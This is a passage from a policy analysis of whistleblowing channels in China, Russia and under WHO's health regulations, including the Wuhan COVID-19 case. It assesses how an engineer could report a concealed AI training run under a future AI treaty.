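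It is also unclear how much the public's reports contributed. Neither set of results attributes any case to a tip. The AI section opened in June, so it can have operated for only about five of the nearly ten weeks before the CAC announced the first-phase results. Officials also had other ways to find violations. Beijing's cyberspace office combined company self-checks with routine patrols, technical screening and checks of leads. Jiangsu province opened its own channel for tips on five kinds of AI violation and said it checked the tips promptly, but gave no numbers. Beijing's regulator has also opened a channel for tips on AI misuse, according to MLex's *Beijing launches public reporting channel for AI misuse oversight*.

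In April 2026, before the AI section opened, the CAC's centre handled 453,000 reports, or about 15,000 a day, according to GMT8 Press' *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026). The monthly national bulletins do not break reports down by category, as the tracker *CIIRC online-report statistics* notes, so nobody outside the CAC can count those about AI. An engineer's account of a hidden training run would arrive among thousands of complaints about pornography and scams, and whoever read it first would need to recognise its importance.

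### Where a report might go

The notice does not explain what happens to a report after the centre receives it. The campaign relied heavily on local cyberspace offices, which supervise the companies in their areas. If the centre sent the engineer's report to the office that supervises the laboratory, it would be following the same practice of local management that often sends petitions back to the officials they concern.

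Local offices both help companies comply and punish violations, and these two jobs may conflict. Zhejiang's office, for example, gave its main platforms individual advice on how to comply, and also punished some AI apps. In July 2026 Hangzhou, the provincial capital, published a draft regulation intended to make the city a national centre of AI innovation, according to Merits & Tree. An official who had spent months helping a company comply, in a city that wanted the company to grow, might prefer to settle a serious breach quietly.

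Companies also receive reports directly. According to Xinhua's *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025), websites and platforms received 18.4 million of the 19.46 million reports about illegal and harmful online information in August 2025, or about 95%. For an engineer reporting an employer, this route has the same flaw as the internal channels at food companies.

### Anonymity, rewards and protection

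The June notice does not promise anonymity, a reward or protection from retaliation. It addresses internet users in general and has no separate procedure for employees. Pichugin's *Сервисная система жалоб населения КНР на нарушения в сети Интернет* (2025), a Russian study of China's online complaint system, concludes that the system's main aim is public security through citizens' self-regulation, along with greater trust in the agencies involved. A system with that aim has less need to protect insiders, because most people who report a rumour or a fake video don't work for whoever made it.

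The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law give the engineer some protection by requiring authorities that receive reports of violations to protect the reporter's lawful rights and keep their details confidential. Neither law specifies what this protection involves, and a report about an undeclared chip cluster might not concern a violation of either one. An engineer whose employer retaliated would probably have to rely on general labour law, which carries very small fines. The engineer would also receive no reward for taking this risk, whereas a worker who reports forged test results at a food company can qualify for one.

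Chinese phone numbers and social media accounts are normally tied to a person's real identity, so a call or message can identify the person reporting even if the centre never asks for a name. WeChat belongs to Tencent, which also makes the AI chatbot Yuanbao, so a Tencent engineer who used WeChat to report the company would be sending the report through its own system.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets forbids people to send state secrets over the internet or ordinary telephone lines without approved protection, and it makes no exception for public reporting sites. An engineer at a state laboratory who uploaded secret training records to the 12377 website could therefore break the law, even though the report went to a Chinese authority. Describing the AI violation in general terms would be safer, but staff would have less reason to believe the report.

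### The planned AI law

A national AI law could solve several of these problems. On 31 July 2026 China's main economic planning agency said it would speed up work on one, a day after the Party's Politburo called for better AI governance. Merits & Tree expects the law to clarify the rules on technical approaches, data use and liability. The firm's summary of the announcement includes no draft provisions or mention of people who report violations, so it is too early to tell whether the law would protect an engineer who reports a violation.

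Recent rules suggest that protecting employees is not a priority. New measures on AI companions and other human-like services, which took effect on 15 July, set special rules for children and older people and stop companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming the machine. As Merits & Tree describes them, the duties all concern how companies treat their users. Hangzhou's draft regulation provides for assessing AI safety risks and responding to emergencies, which could give a local office a reason to listen to an engineer, but its main purpose is to promote the industry.

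Even without a chapter on whistleblowers, the law could make the 12377 line more useful if it imposed duties on developers before they release a model. In Illinois, the governor signed a law on 6 July that requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits and report their models' risks to the state government. If China required similar reports, a laboratory that hid a dangerous capability or lied about a training run would be breaking Chinese law whether or not it launched a product. The engineer would then have a domestic violation to report, although the CAC would still need to add it to the list. Even a much better list would not help with violations that the Party's central leadership had ordered, because the CAC is an office of that leadership.

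## The Wuhan doctors and the international rules on disease reporting

In most of China's domestic channels, local officials can hold back a report. After the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, the government built a reporting system for infectious diseases that was designed to bypass them. The system failed in Wuhan in December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, learned of the outbreak from the internet, and its rules then required it to ask the Chinese government whether the news was true.

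### The system built after SARS

China started its direct reporting system in 2004, after SARS, a severe respiratory disease, had spread partly because local leaders were reluctant to pass on bad news. Hospitals enter a patient's details into a computer, and health officials in Beijing can see them within hours. The political scientist Dali Yang (2026) describes the system as an attempt to get around layers of bureaucratic delay in a country with weak legal safeguards and heavy political interference.

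Doctors could report a case through the system before they knew what the disease was, because it had a category for "pneumonia of unknown etiology", meaning cases with no identified cause that did not respond to the usual treatment. Yang Gonghuan, a retired official who helped set up the system, told the New York Times that this was a way to catch an outbreak at the beginning. The newspaper's investigation, which the New Zealand Herald republished, also describes earlier successes. In November 2019, for example, the national disease control centre warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. That July, more than 8,200 officials had taken part in an online outbreak drill.

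Hospitals also answered to local Party and health bodies, which weakened the system. Over the years they had often deferred to local health officials about troublesome infections, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. The national centre was not free to publish what it received. Echowall explains that the centre is one of about a hundred bodies under the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, and that the Commission is legally responsible for releasing information about infectious diseases.

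### What happened in Wuhan

Xinhua (2020) published a chronology compiled by the National Supervisory Commission, which normally investigates officials for corruption and other misconduct. According to the chronology, Zhang Jixian, the head of respiratory medicine at a Wuhan hospital, told the hospital about three patients with unexplained pneumonia on 27 December 2019. The hospital told the district disease control centre, and the city's centre investigated and ran tests the same day. Two days later the hospital reported four more cases, all from the Huanan seafood market. The city health commission sent experts and moved the patients to a specialist hospital that evening.

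The doctors had reported promptly and the city had responded, but the reports went no further. By 30 December local disease control centres had counted 25 cases, according to a leaked internal document that the New York Times cites, but nobody had entered them in the national system. Dali Yang told the newspaper that the local health administration "clearly made a choice" not to use the system.

On 30 December the city health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the illness. Someone anonymously posted the first online within 12 minutes and the second within about ten. Gao Fu, the head of the national centre, reportedly saw the information online and raised the alarm, which the official system had failed to do in three days. A team from Beijing reached Wuhan by the next morning.

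That same day, Ai Fen, the director of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, received the laboratory results of a patient who was not responding to treatment, according to *China's international responsibility for the COVID-19 pandemic (Part 1)* (Bagares, 2020). The results listed a SARS coronavirus. Ai told the hospital's public health and infection control departments and sent a doctor at another hospital a picture of the results with the word "SARS" circled in red.

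In an interview with the Chinese magazine People in March 2020, Ai said that the hospital's internal supervision office summoned her on 2 January. An official there accused her of spreading rumours and damaging the city's stability and development, and told her to warn roughly 200 staff in her department, in person rather than by text message, not to discuss the illness. Ai had used the hospital's own channel, but this did not protect her once the same information had spread outside it. Censors removed the interview soon after the magazine published it.

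Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, got his information from a colleague. At 17:43 on 30 December he told a WeChat group of former classmates that seven people from the market had SARS. He added a test result and a short video of a lung scan. An hour later he corrected himself, writing that the patients had a coronavirus whose type was still unknown. He asked the group to warn their families but not to pass this on. Screenshots soon spread widely.

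Hospital leaders questioned Li the next morning and told him to write a statement about what he had done. On 3 January he went to a police station, where an officer had him sign a letter of reprimand. The letter included a threat of arrest, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*. Li went back to work, treated an infected patient on 6 January and developed a fever four days later. He died on 7 February, aged 34.

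Some of the first cases finally entered the national system on 3 January. That day the city also began counting patients as cases only if they had a link to the market, directly or through another patient. This excluded many cases that would have shown that the disease was spreading from person to person. An official at a district disease control centre told a doctor at Li's hospital to report cases only after hearing from superiors. For most of the first half of January, the city maintained that there were no new infections.

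A third group of experts from outside the city finished its assessment on 19 January and told senior officials in Beijing that the situation was grim. The government confirmed human-to-human transmission the next day and locked Wuhan down on 23 January. One modelling study that the New York Times cites estimated that acting a week earlier could have cut infections by two-thirds, and another estimated that acting three weeks earlier could have prevented 95% of China's cases.

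### The inquiry of March 2020

The National Supervisory Commission announced an inquiry on the day Li died, amid public grief and anger. Its team spoke to officials from the city's Party committee, government and police, and from its health, propaganda and internet departments, and collected more than 240 documents. It published its findings on 19 March, about 40 days later.

The team found that Li had not intended to disturb public order. It noted that he had forwarded unverified information that was partly wrong, since the disease was not SARS, but concluded that his messages had helped get the outbreak taken seriously. It called the reprimand improper and the police procedure irregular. The officer who questioned Li had signed the letter with both their own name and that of a colleague who had not been there. The hospital had asked Li for a statement but had not formally punished him or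 changed his duties.

The team could only recommend that the local supervisory authorities correct the matter. Wuhan's police withdrew the letter and apologised to Li's family within hours, according to Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020). Taiwan News reported that a deputy station chief received a demerit and the officer who reprimanded Li received an admonition. These punishments were mild, and neither officer lost their job. Li's family also received 785,000 yuan in compensation for a death at work, plus funeral costs.

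The inquiry was narrow. The commission's spokesperson was asked about the reprimands of "Li Wenliang and others", but answered only about Li. The published report does not mention Ai Fen or explain why the early cases stayed out of the national system. The spokesperson said that other departments would investigate officials who had been slow to respond to the outbreak. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) criticises the report for acknowledging police misconduct without pursuing the question further.

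The spokesperson also objected to "hostile forces" that had called Li an anti-establishment hero, and stressed that he was a Party member. The case is an awkward precedent for other whistleblowers because the commission was defending someone who had warned friends in private, was loyal to the Party, and had turned out to be substantially right. Li was also dead and famous by then, and it is hard to know whether the commission would have taken up the case of a living, unknown doctor.

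China's revised law on infectious diseases, in force since September 2025, bars anyone from interfering with outbreak reports and protects people who lawfully report an unexplained disease from liability if it turns out to be a false alarm. These protections would help a doctor in Zhang Jixian's position. It is less clear that they would have helped Li, because a message to former classmates is not a report to the authorities.

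### Local and national responsibility

There is good evidence that officials in Wuhan kept early cases out of the national system and later restricted which ones counted. Their motives are less certain. Shao Yiming, a virologist at the national centre, thought that Wuhan's leaders expected the outbreak to fade as bird flu had, so bad judgement may have mattered as much as a wish to hide it. The central leadership dismissed two health officials and later the Party secretaries of Hubei province and Wuhan. Hong Kong Free Press' *Coronavirus Wuhan police inappropriately punished whistleblower doctor Li Wenliang* (2020) describes an effort by Beijing to direct criticism towards the province.

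But Beijing knew about the outbreak by 31 December at the latest, so local secrecy cannot explain everything that followed. On 14 January national health officials privately told their provincial counterparts to prepare for a possible pandemic. They did not warn the public until 20 January, and Associated Press' *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021) counts this as a six-day delay by the leadership. Wuhan's mayor told state television that month that a local government could release information about an outbreak only with authorisation. Although he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, his description fits the law.

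The national centre registered no cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January, even though hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere. It remains disputed who caused this gap, and Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report the cases or national officials had failed to record them. It is also unclear when Wuhan formally told Beijing about the outbreak, because the national centre said in its announcements only that it "learned of" the illness. Feng Zijian, the centre's deputy director, said that Wuhan's health commission had not activated the direct reporting system "that expeditiously", according to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020).

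The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, concluded that local and national authorities could both have acted more forcefully in January. China protested that the panel was unfairly judging a period when officials were still trying to understand the disease, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. Yanzhong Huang, a specialist in Chinese health policy, attributes the failure mainly to politics and institutions, but credits the same political system with later stopping the spread.

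In treaty terms, the handling of the outbreak began as something like a violation hidden from the central government. There is no good evidence that the leadership told Wuhan to conceal the first cases, but once Beijing knew and kept quiet, the case became harder to distinguish from a violation the leadership had ordered.

### What the international rules require

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how states and WHO deal with diseases that may cross borders. Older versions relied on governments to report their own outbreaks. After SARS, states rewrote the rules in 2005 so that WHO could also use information from doctors, journalists and anyone else.

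Article 6 still makes governments the main source. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. Articles 9 and 10 cover reports from elsewhere, and their current wording appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024):

| Step | Who acts | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the outside report | WHO | Required if WHO takes the report into account |
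| Tell the state concerned and ask for verification | WHO | Required before WHO acts on the report |
| Acknowledge the request | The state | Within 24 hours |
| Supply the public health information it has | The state | Within 24 hours |
| Offer to help assess the risk | WHO | Required if the event may be an international emergency |
| Tell other states if the state declines help | WHO | WHO "should" do this if the risk is serious enough |

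Under Article 9, WHO must make the information it receives available to member states, and "only where it is duly justified may WHO maintain the confidentiality of the source". The regulations do not define "duly justified", though a realistic risk of prison for the informant ought to qualify. They also do not ban retaliation against informants.

The rules define verification as information from the state itself that confirms the status of an event on its territory. WHO can judge for itself whether a doctor's evidence is credible, but under this definition such evidence cannot verify an outbreak, however strong it is.

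The latest amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They left Article 9 unchanged, but under Article 10 WHO now "should", rather than "may", share information about a serious risk when a state turns down its offer of help. This makes it harder for WHO to defend staying silent, though "should" is still weaker than "shall". Each state must also have a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules, in addition to the contact office that already dealt with WHO. A new committee of member states will promote cooperation but cannot punish anyone for breaking the rules.

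WHO's *International Health Regulations* states that the amended text applies to 182 of the 196 participating states. China and Russia did not reject it, but the United States did, arguing that the changes would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, according to HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025).

### A report that goes back to the government

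WHO's handling of the Wuhan outbreak followed these articles fairly closely. On 31 December, its China office found a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and WHO's monitoring system picked up a media report through ProMED, an outbreak alert service based in the US. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 and 2 January and received some on 3 January, according to WHO's timeline (2020). China therefore took longer than the 24 hours allowed to supply the information it had. The timeline does not show whether China acknowledged the first request in time.

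Accounts differ on how WHO first learned of the outbreak. The New York Times reported that the Chinese government informed WHO's office on 31 December. WHO's director had also said that the first report came "from China", without identifying the sender. The South China Morning Post's *WHO revises coronavirus timeline* points out that, according to the later timeline, WHO's own staff found the statement.

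If Li had instead sent the test result to WHO on 30 December, WHO would have had to put the report to the Chinese government before acting on it. Even if WHO had withheld his name, the image could have identified him, because it came from one patient's results at one hospital and few people had seen them by then. The government could have asked Wuhan to check the claim, which would have put the inquiry in the hands of the officials who had kept the cases out of the national system. This referral back, on an international scale, would also have exposed the doctors to the people with the most reason to silence them. The World Anti-Doping Agency has faced a similar problem with reports about Russian athletes.

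Verification can also make false reassurance more credible. On 14 January WHO tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". The investigators relied on case figures that Wuhan's own criteria had kept low. WHO warned at a press briefing the same day that limited human-to-human transmission was possible, but it could not settle the question without independent access to the patients.

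WHO has good reasons to consult the state first. Many rumours of outbreaks are false, and a false alarm can badly damage a country's trade and travel. The national government usually has the laboratories and patient records needed to check, and it may be grateful for the warning if local officials are hiding an outbreak. WHO's inquiry goes straight to the national government, so a city health commission cannot intercept it. In this case Beijing already had a team in Wuhan when WHO first asked, so the leadership probably learned little from the request.

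### What WHO can do when a state does not cooperate

WHO does not need a state's permission to question it or to alert other governments. If the state misses the 24-hour limits for answering, it is in breach from a known date. Article 11 restricts how WHO may share what a state has officially notified, but not how it may share unofficial reports from inside the country. WHO must consult the state about its intention to share information, and the state may object but has no veto.

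WHO has used this freedom at least once. In September 2019 it received unofficial reports that a person in Tanzania had died of suspected Ebola. The government said there was no Ebola in the country, but did not share its test results or send samples for outside confirmation. WHO then published a notice describing what it had heard and what Tanzania had withheld. No outbreak followed, and the reports may have been wrong, but the case shows that a government's denial does not always stop WHO from making such reports public.

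In January 2020 WHO did not reach that stage, because China answered. WHO alerted all member states on 5 January, five days after it first saw the news. By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had already announced plans to screen travellers, without waiting for verification, according to the Independent Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). The panel concluded that information had not become available quickly enough and that some of the duties to share it were too vague.

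Partial cooperation may be harder for WHO to handle than an open refusal. A government that supplies a little information each week has not clearly declined to collaborate, and WHO risks losing even that information if it complains. The Associated Press obtained recordings of internal meetings which show that WHO staff were frustrated by how little China was sharing in January, while WHO publicly praised China's openness. WHO could reasonably have thought that praise was the best way to get its experts into the country.

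Publicity is also no substitute for access to the site of an outbreak. WHO may offer to help with an on-site assessment, but the state can refuse. The Independent Panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021), a statement on a study in The Lancet, called for changes that would leave WHO "able to investigate rapidly". The 2025 amendments did not give WHO a right to enter a country without its consent.

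An outbreak eventually produces evidence that no government can suppress. Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January, and Japan reported one two days later. An illegal training run might leave no such evidence abroad, so an AI treaty body that had to ask the state to verify an engineer's report could have only the report and the state's denial to go on.

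## Appeals to the president and prosecutors in Russia

Every year millions of people in Russia write to the president or complain to a prosecutor. A single federal law sets the basic rules for these appeals and for letters to ministries, governors and local governments.

### The 2006 appeals law

Law No. 59-FZ of 2006 implements Article 33 of the constitution, which lets citizens appeal to state bodies, either individually or as a group. Foreigners can generally use the law too. An appeal can be a proposal, a request or a complaint.

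If an engineer in a Russian laboratory writes to a ministry about a hidden training run, the ministry has three days to register the letter. If the matter belongs to another office, the ministry must forward the letter within seven more days and tell the engineer where it went. The engineer should get a written answer within 30 days of registration, though officials can extend this by up to 30 days in exceptional cases. This limit applies to most complaints, including accusations, while China's 60-day limit covers only personal claims. But the Russian law guarantees only an answer, which can be a refusal.

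A letter must give the writer's name and postal address. The rules for electronic appeals became stricter in March 2025, when Federal Law No. 547-FZ (2024) took effect. Electronic appeals must now be sent through the state services portal or another official system or website that can identify the sender, so an ordinary email no longer qualifies. The amendment also lets the police and the security and intelligence services set their own procedures for electronic appeals. It did not change the 30-day limit, the treatment of anonymous letters, or the bans on referring complaints back and persecuting the people who make them.

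An office does not have to answer an anonymous letter. But if the letter describes an unlawful act and identifies the person responsible, the office must send it to the agency with power over the matter. The engineer could therefore mail an unsigned letter naming the laboratory's director and have some legal basis to expect it to reach a competent agency, but would have no way to find out what the agency did.

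Article 8 forbids passing a complaint to the body or official whose decision or conduct it challenges. If nobody else has authority over the matter, the office must return the complaint and explain that the writer can go to court. The ban protects people who complain about the state, but a private laboratory is neither a state body nor an official, so the ban would not obviously stop a ministry from sending the letter to the laboratory for comment. It would also allow the president's office to forward the letter to a ministry that funds the laboratory, as long as the engineer had not accused the ministry.

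Article 6 forbids persecuting people for an appeal that criticises officials or defends somebody's rights, so it might not protect someone who reports that a company has exceeded a limit on computing power. The article sets no penalty, but officials who break the rules on handling appeals can be fined 5,000 to 10,000 roubles under the code of administrative offences. A traffic offence might carry a similar fine. A court can also make people who submit appeals repay what an agency spent on checking a claim they knew was false.

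### The president's appeals office

A department of the presidential administration handles letters to the president and runs a public reception office near the Kremlin. Putin receives several thousand appeals a day, according to Vedomosti's *Песков рассказал, сколько обращений граждан ежедневно передают Путину* (2026), so he can read very few of them.

The department has published monthly summaries that sort the letters by subject. De Vogel (2023) analysed those for 2021 and 2022 in *The Evolving Concerns of Russians After the Invasion of Ukraine*. The office received about 1.44 million submissions between January 2021 and August 2022. It used some 1,200 differently worded topics over the two years, which de Vogel suspects may have been meant to hide trends. The topics are also bland, and one such as "activities of the executive authorities" doesn't show whether the writer was complaining.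 An outsider could not tell from such a summary that an engineer had reported an AI laboratory.

The subjects of appeals changed quickly with events. Economic worries made up 31% of appeals in March 2022, just after the invasion of Ukraine, but by December the office received only 291 letters about the economy. Family and disability benefits accounted for 56% in May. In October, after Putin ordered a mobilisation, 47% concerned foreign policy or the military. The war also increased the total, which had passed 100,000 letters a month by late 2023, according to *Ever-More Russians Write Putin Complaining About Impact of War in Ukraine* (Goble, 2023).

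Many of these letters go back to the regions they came from. In 2024 the presidential administration sent officials in the republic of Tatarstan about 7,100 instructions on citizens' requests, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Citizens prefer to complain to Putin*. An instruction from Moscow presumably gets more attention than a letter from a resident, but the regional government also learns from it that somebody has complained.

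The same article covers some 31,700 appeals that people sent directly to Tatarstan's leader. His office forwarded more than 26,400 of them to other authorities, which sent back 13,600 responses. It recorded 473 positive decisions, or about 1.5% of the appeals. The success rate may be higher, because the 473 may not include problems that other authorities solved. Only 12 of the 729 people who asked to meet the leader got a meeting.

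Russians can also appeal as a group, which carries some risk for petitioners in China. In September 2025, up to 1,000 people queued at the presidential reception office to submit complaints about toll roads, demolitions and benefit cuts, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds Line Up Outside Putin's Office* (2025). The organisers included Boris Nadezhdin, who had tried to run for president against Putin. Open protest is dangerous in Russia, and filing complaints gave people a lawful reason to gather. Joining a public queue full of opposition supporters would be a poor first step for an engineer with confidential evidence.

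### The Direct Line and the state services portal

Once a year Putin answers questions from the public on live television in the Direct Line, which now shares a broadcast with his annual press conference. The Kremlin collected almost three million appeals in two weeks for the December 2025 programme, according to Adnkronos' *Kremlin, ‘almost 3 million questions for Putin’* (2025). Four days before the programme scheduled for 10 December 2026, it had received 1,372,940, according to Мулько's *Количество обращений на прямую линию с Путиным почти достигло 1,4 млн* (2026).

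Илюхин (2026), in *На прямую линию с Путиным поступило почти 1,2 млн обращений*, gives the main subjects as of 4 December:

| Subject | Share of appeals |
|---|---|
| Social policy | 17% |
| Infrastructure | 12% |
| State and society | 11% |
| The war in Ukraine | 11% |
| The economy | 10% |

These figures come from GigaChat, an AI model made by the state-controlled bank Sberbank. In TASS's *More than 1.7 mln submissions filed for Putin’s Q&A session* (2024), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov says the Kremlin turned to AI in 2024 because sorting the messages by hand would have taken a year. Software is good at counting complaints about hospitals and heating, but it could easily misfile a single message about falsified training logs. Putin also has time for only a few dozen questions on air.

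Questions that are not aired can still get a response. The People's Front (2026), a movement that Putin founded, helps to receive and sort the appeals, contacts the agencies responsible and checks whether people are satisfied with the result. This is more follow-up than most Chinese petitioners can expect. But the movement's website calls it "Putin's team", so it would be unlikely to help anyone whose complaint embarrassed the president.

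The state services portal, Gosuslugi, handles more routine matters. It received 96,485 inquiries and messages in 2025, apparently from Tatarstan alone, according to the republic's human rights commissioner in *SIS RT "Public Control" and Feedback platform* (2026). Tatarstan also runs its own system for reporting local problems, which published 89,186 notifications that year, mostly about roads, public spaces and housing. About 77% of them (68,883) led to action. This success rate is weak evidence of how the authorities would treat an accusation against a laboratory, because anyone can see whether a city has filled a pothole, and filling it seldom threatens an official's career.

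### Complaints to prosecutors

Under the Russian Federation's *Federal Law on the Public Prosecution System* (1992), prosecutors check whether government agencies and companies obey the law, in addition to taking criminals to court. An engineer could therefore complain to them about a private laboratory as well as a state one.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Дело № АКПИ25-796* (2025) that prosecutors must deal with any appeal that contains information about a breach of the law. The prosecution service is a single national hierarchy in which every prosecutor answers to a superior and ultimately to the Prosecutor General. This makes local prosecutors less dependent on a governor or mayor than their Chinese counterparts are on local Party committees. The law on prosecutors has its own ban on sending a complaint to the body it challenges.

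If a district prosecutor rejects the complaint, the engineer can appeal to the regional office and then to the Prosecutor General's Office in Moscow, or go to court. A deputy Prosecutor General will meet people in person only after a department head has signed a reply to them, and the Prosecutor General will normally do so only after a deputy has signed one. Even then, staff decide whether there are grounds for a meeting. A lawyer, Mikhnov, challenged these rules, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody has an unconditional right to a meeting.

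Prosecutors who find a violation have several options:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Protest | Asks a body to cancel or change an unlawful decision, normally within ten days |
| Submission | Requires an agency or company to correct a violation within a month and report back |
| Warning | Tells an official in writing not to commit a planned violation |
| Administrative case | Can lead to a fine or other penalty |
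| Referral to investigators | Asks them to consider a criminal case |
| Lawsuit | Asks a court to order a remedy |

A submission would probably be the most useful measure against a hidden training run, because prosecutors can demand documents and explanations before issuing one. A company that ignores a prosecutor's lawful demand risks a fine of up to 100,000 roubles or the suspension of its business for up to 90 days. A suspension would worry a large AI laboratory much more than the fine. Prosecutors can't open a criminal investigation themselves.

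Prosecutors received 7.7 million appeals in 2025, according to the report that Prosecutor General Aleksandr Gutsan gave to the upper house of parliament in April 2026, which his office has published. The number had increased, which Gutsan saw as a sign of growing trust, though it could equally mean that people had more to complain about. Prosecutors confirmed one in three appeals about children, labour rights, healthcare, housing and the environment. That is a high rate, if accurate, but Gutsan gave no figure for complaints about the police, the army or the security services.

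The report also claims that nearly 1,000 officials lost their posts in 2025 for "loss of confidence" at the request of prosecutors, a third more than the year before. Prosecutors evidently can get officials removed, but the report does not show how many of these cases began with a complaint from a subordinate.

The prosecution service still depends on the president, who chooses the Prosecutor General. Putin opened its board meeting in March 2026 and set out its priorities, according to the Prosecutor General's Office (2026). Prosecutors could therefore be a strong channel for reporting a laboratory that had deceived the Kremlin, but they would be useless for reporting a violation that the Kremlin had ordered.

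### Alexei Dymovsky's video to Putin

Alexei Dymovsky was a police major in Novorossiysk, a port on the Black Sea. In November 2009 he posted videos online in which he wore his uniform and addressed Putin, then prime minister. He complained of low pay and long hours, and accused his superiors of making officers solve crimes that had never happened and jail innocent people. He said he had been promoted after promising to jail an innocent person. He offered to meet Putin and help expose corruption in the police. Within days hundreds of thousands of people had watched the videos.

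The police dismissed Dymovsky almost immediately. The interior minister ordered an inquiry, and the ministry soon announced that it had not confirmed his allegations. Dymovsky had written to an authority above the ministry, but his complaint was in effect referred back to it, and it investigated its own officers. Its finding is therefore weak evidence that he was wrong, though he did not publicly prove his most serious claims.

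Investigators then opened a fraud case against him, accusing him of taking a small sum of police money. He was in jail from January to March 2010. The case may have had some basis, but retaliation is the more likely explanation, because nobody had pursued him for it before the videos. In February unknown attackers beat Vadim Karastelev, a local human rights activist who had campaigned for him.

Other police officers posted similar videos, and President Dmitry Medvedev announced a police reform that December. Dymovsky probably added to the pressure for reform, though a police officer's shooting spree in a Moscow supermarket earlier that year had already caused public outrage. In July 2010 Russia banned police officers from publicly criticising their superiors and state bodies, a ban Russian media called the "Dymovsky amendment".

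Dymovsky went public, so his case does not show what would have happened if he had sent a confidential appeal. However, the appeals law was already in force, and its ban on persecution did not protect him. Parliament later considered a bill to protect people who report corruption but never passed it.

### Soldiers and their families

Since 2022 soldiers and their relatives have used these channels to appeal about the war in Ukraine. The presidential office recorded more than 8,000 appeals concerning the Defence Ministry in the first months of the invasion, according to The Moscow Times' *Over 8K Complaints Filed Against Defense Ministry Amid War In Ukraine* (2022), which relays an investigation by the outlet iStories. iStories first reported 42,000 and later corrected the number. The largest group, 3,029, concerned the use of Russian forces abroad, and 65 were about missing or captured soldiers.

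Complaints about money have often succeeded. Gutsan reported that prosecutors helped more than 600,000 people, mainly soldiers and their families, obtain 18.5 billion roubles in support payments in 2025, or about 30,000 roubles each. Prosecutors also pushed agencies to share records of wounded soldiers, because many delays came from army units and enlistment offices failing to exchange information. During the December 2024 broadcast, Putin heard that soldiers fighting in Russia's Kursk region were not getting pay that those in Ukraine received. He said he had not known and promised to backdate the money to August.

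Complaints about how commanders use their men have had much worse results. In February 2023, mobilised soldiers from the Irkutsk region appealed to Putin by video, saying that commanders were sending them to storm fortified positions without proper support. The regional governor promised to have the complaint checked. Within weeks, more videos and accounts from relatives described another assault with heavy losses. The men were still serving under the commanders they had accused, and those commanders could send them almost anywhere.

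Wives of mobilised men founded a movement called Put Domoy ("The Way Home"), which began by appealing to Putin and other officials to bring the men home. Many of the women stressed that they were not against the state. The authorities refused the demand, and in May 2024 they declared the movement and one of its leaders, Maria Andreeva, "foreign agents", a label that brings heavy reporting duties and bars people from many public roles.

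Tatarstan's human rights commissioner described a December 2025 session at the presidential reception office in *Today, I held a citizen's reception at the Reception Office* (2025). One visitor was a parent looking for a son missing in the war. The commissioner gave explanations and discussed possible solutions, but did not report whether the son was found.

The difference between these outcomes probably has little to do with how well people complained. Paying a family what the law already promises costs money and makes the president look generous, whereas withdrawing a regiment or sending mobilised men home would change how the Kremlin fights the war. According to TASS's *Putin studies questions from Russians for upcoming Q&A session in detail*, Peskov told television channel Rossiya-24 before one year's broadcast that soldiers were asking fewer pressing questions, and he took this as proof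 that the authorities were solving their problems. But some soldiers may have stopped expecting an answer or become afraid to ask.

### What the appeals do for the Kremlin

In *Shoring Up Autocracy* (2021), the American political scientist Hannah Chapman used a survey experiment and opinion data from around the time of a real Direct Line broadcast, and found that awareness of the programme raised approval of Putin. The explanation is that the programme makes people feel they can take part in politics, although Putin gives up no power. Chapman's book *Dialogue with the Dictator* (2024) develops the argument and looks at how such programmes help the Kremlin manage information. If awareness alone improves Putin's standing, the Kremlin can benefit from millions of appeals without resolving most of them.

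Appeals also help shift blame to lower levels of government. Putin announced the mobilisation of September 2022, but regional and local officials had to carry it out. De Vogel found that 22% of the following month's appeals concerned the work of regional and local authorities, and only 3.6% that of federal authorities. People may have blamed the regions because they saw the chaos there, or they may have avoided criticising Putin in a letter addressed to him. De Vogel points out that the writers have to identify themselves and are probably mostly people who support or tolerate the government.

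The custom of appealing to the leader rests on the idea that he would act if he knew about people's problems. In April 2026 a celebrity called Aiza suggested in a video that Putin was probably unaware of these problems because he saw only specially prepared briefings. Although her criticism was mild and gave Putin an excuse, she soon deleted the video, citing media attention and "threats", according to The Moscow Times' *The People Are Afraid of You* (2026).

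Blame-shifting could be useful to an engineer. A laboratory director who had hidden a training run from Moscow would be a convenient culprit, and punishing the director would show other treaty members that Russia took its obligations seriously. But blame-shifting is dangerous if the order came from above, because the Kremlin could publicly blame the director or the engineer and continue the project elsewhere.

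### The 2026 AI bill

In July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a bill on AI. It is unclear whether the bill gives employees a dedicated way to report violations, but they may not need one, because prosecutors take complaints about breaches of any Russian law. If the bill required developers to declare large training runs or report dangerous capabilities, an engineer could report a false declaration to a prosecutor. Otherwise, the engineer's complaint would have to be about a breach of some other Russian law.

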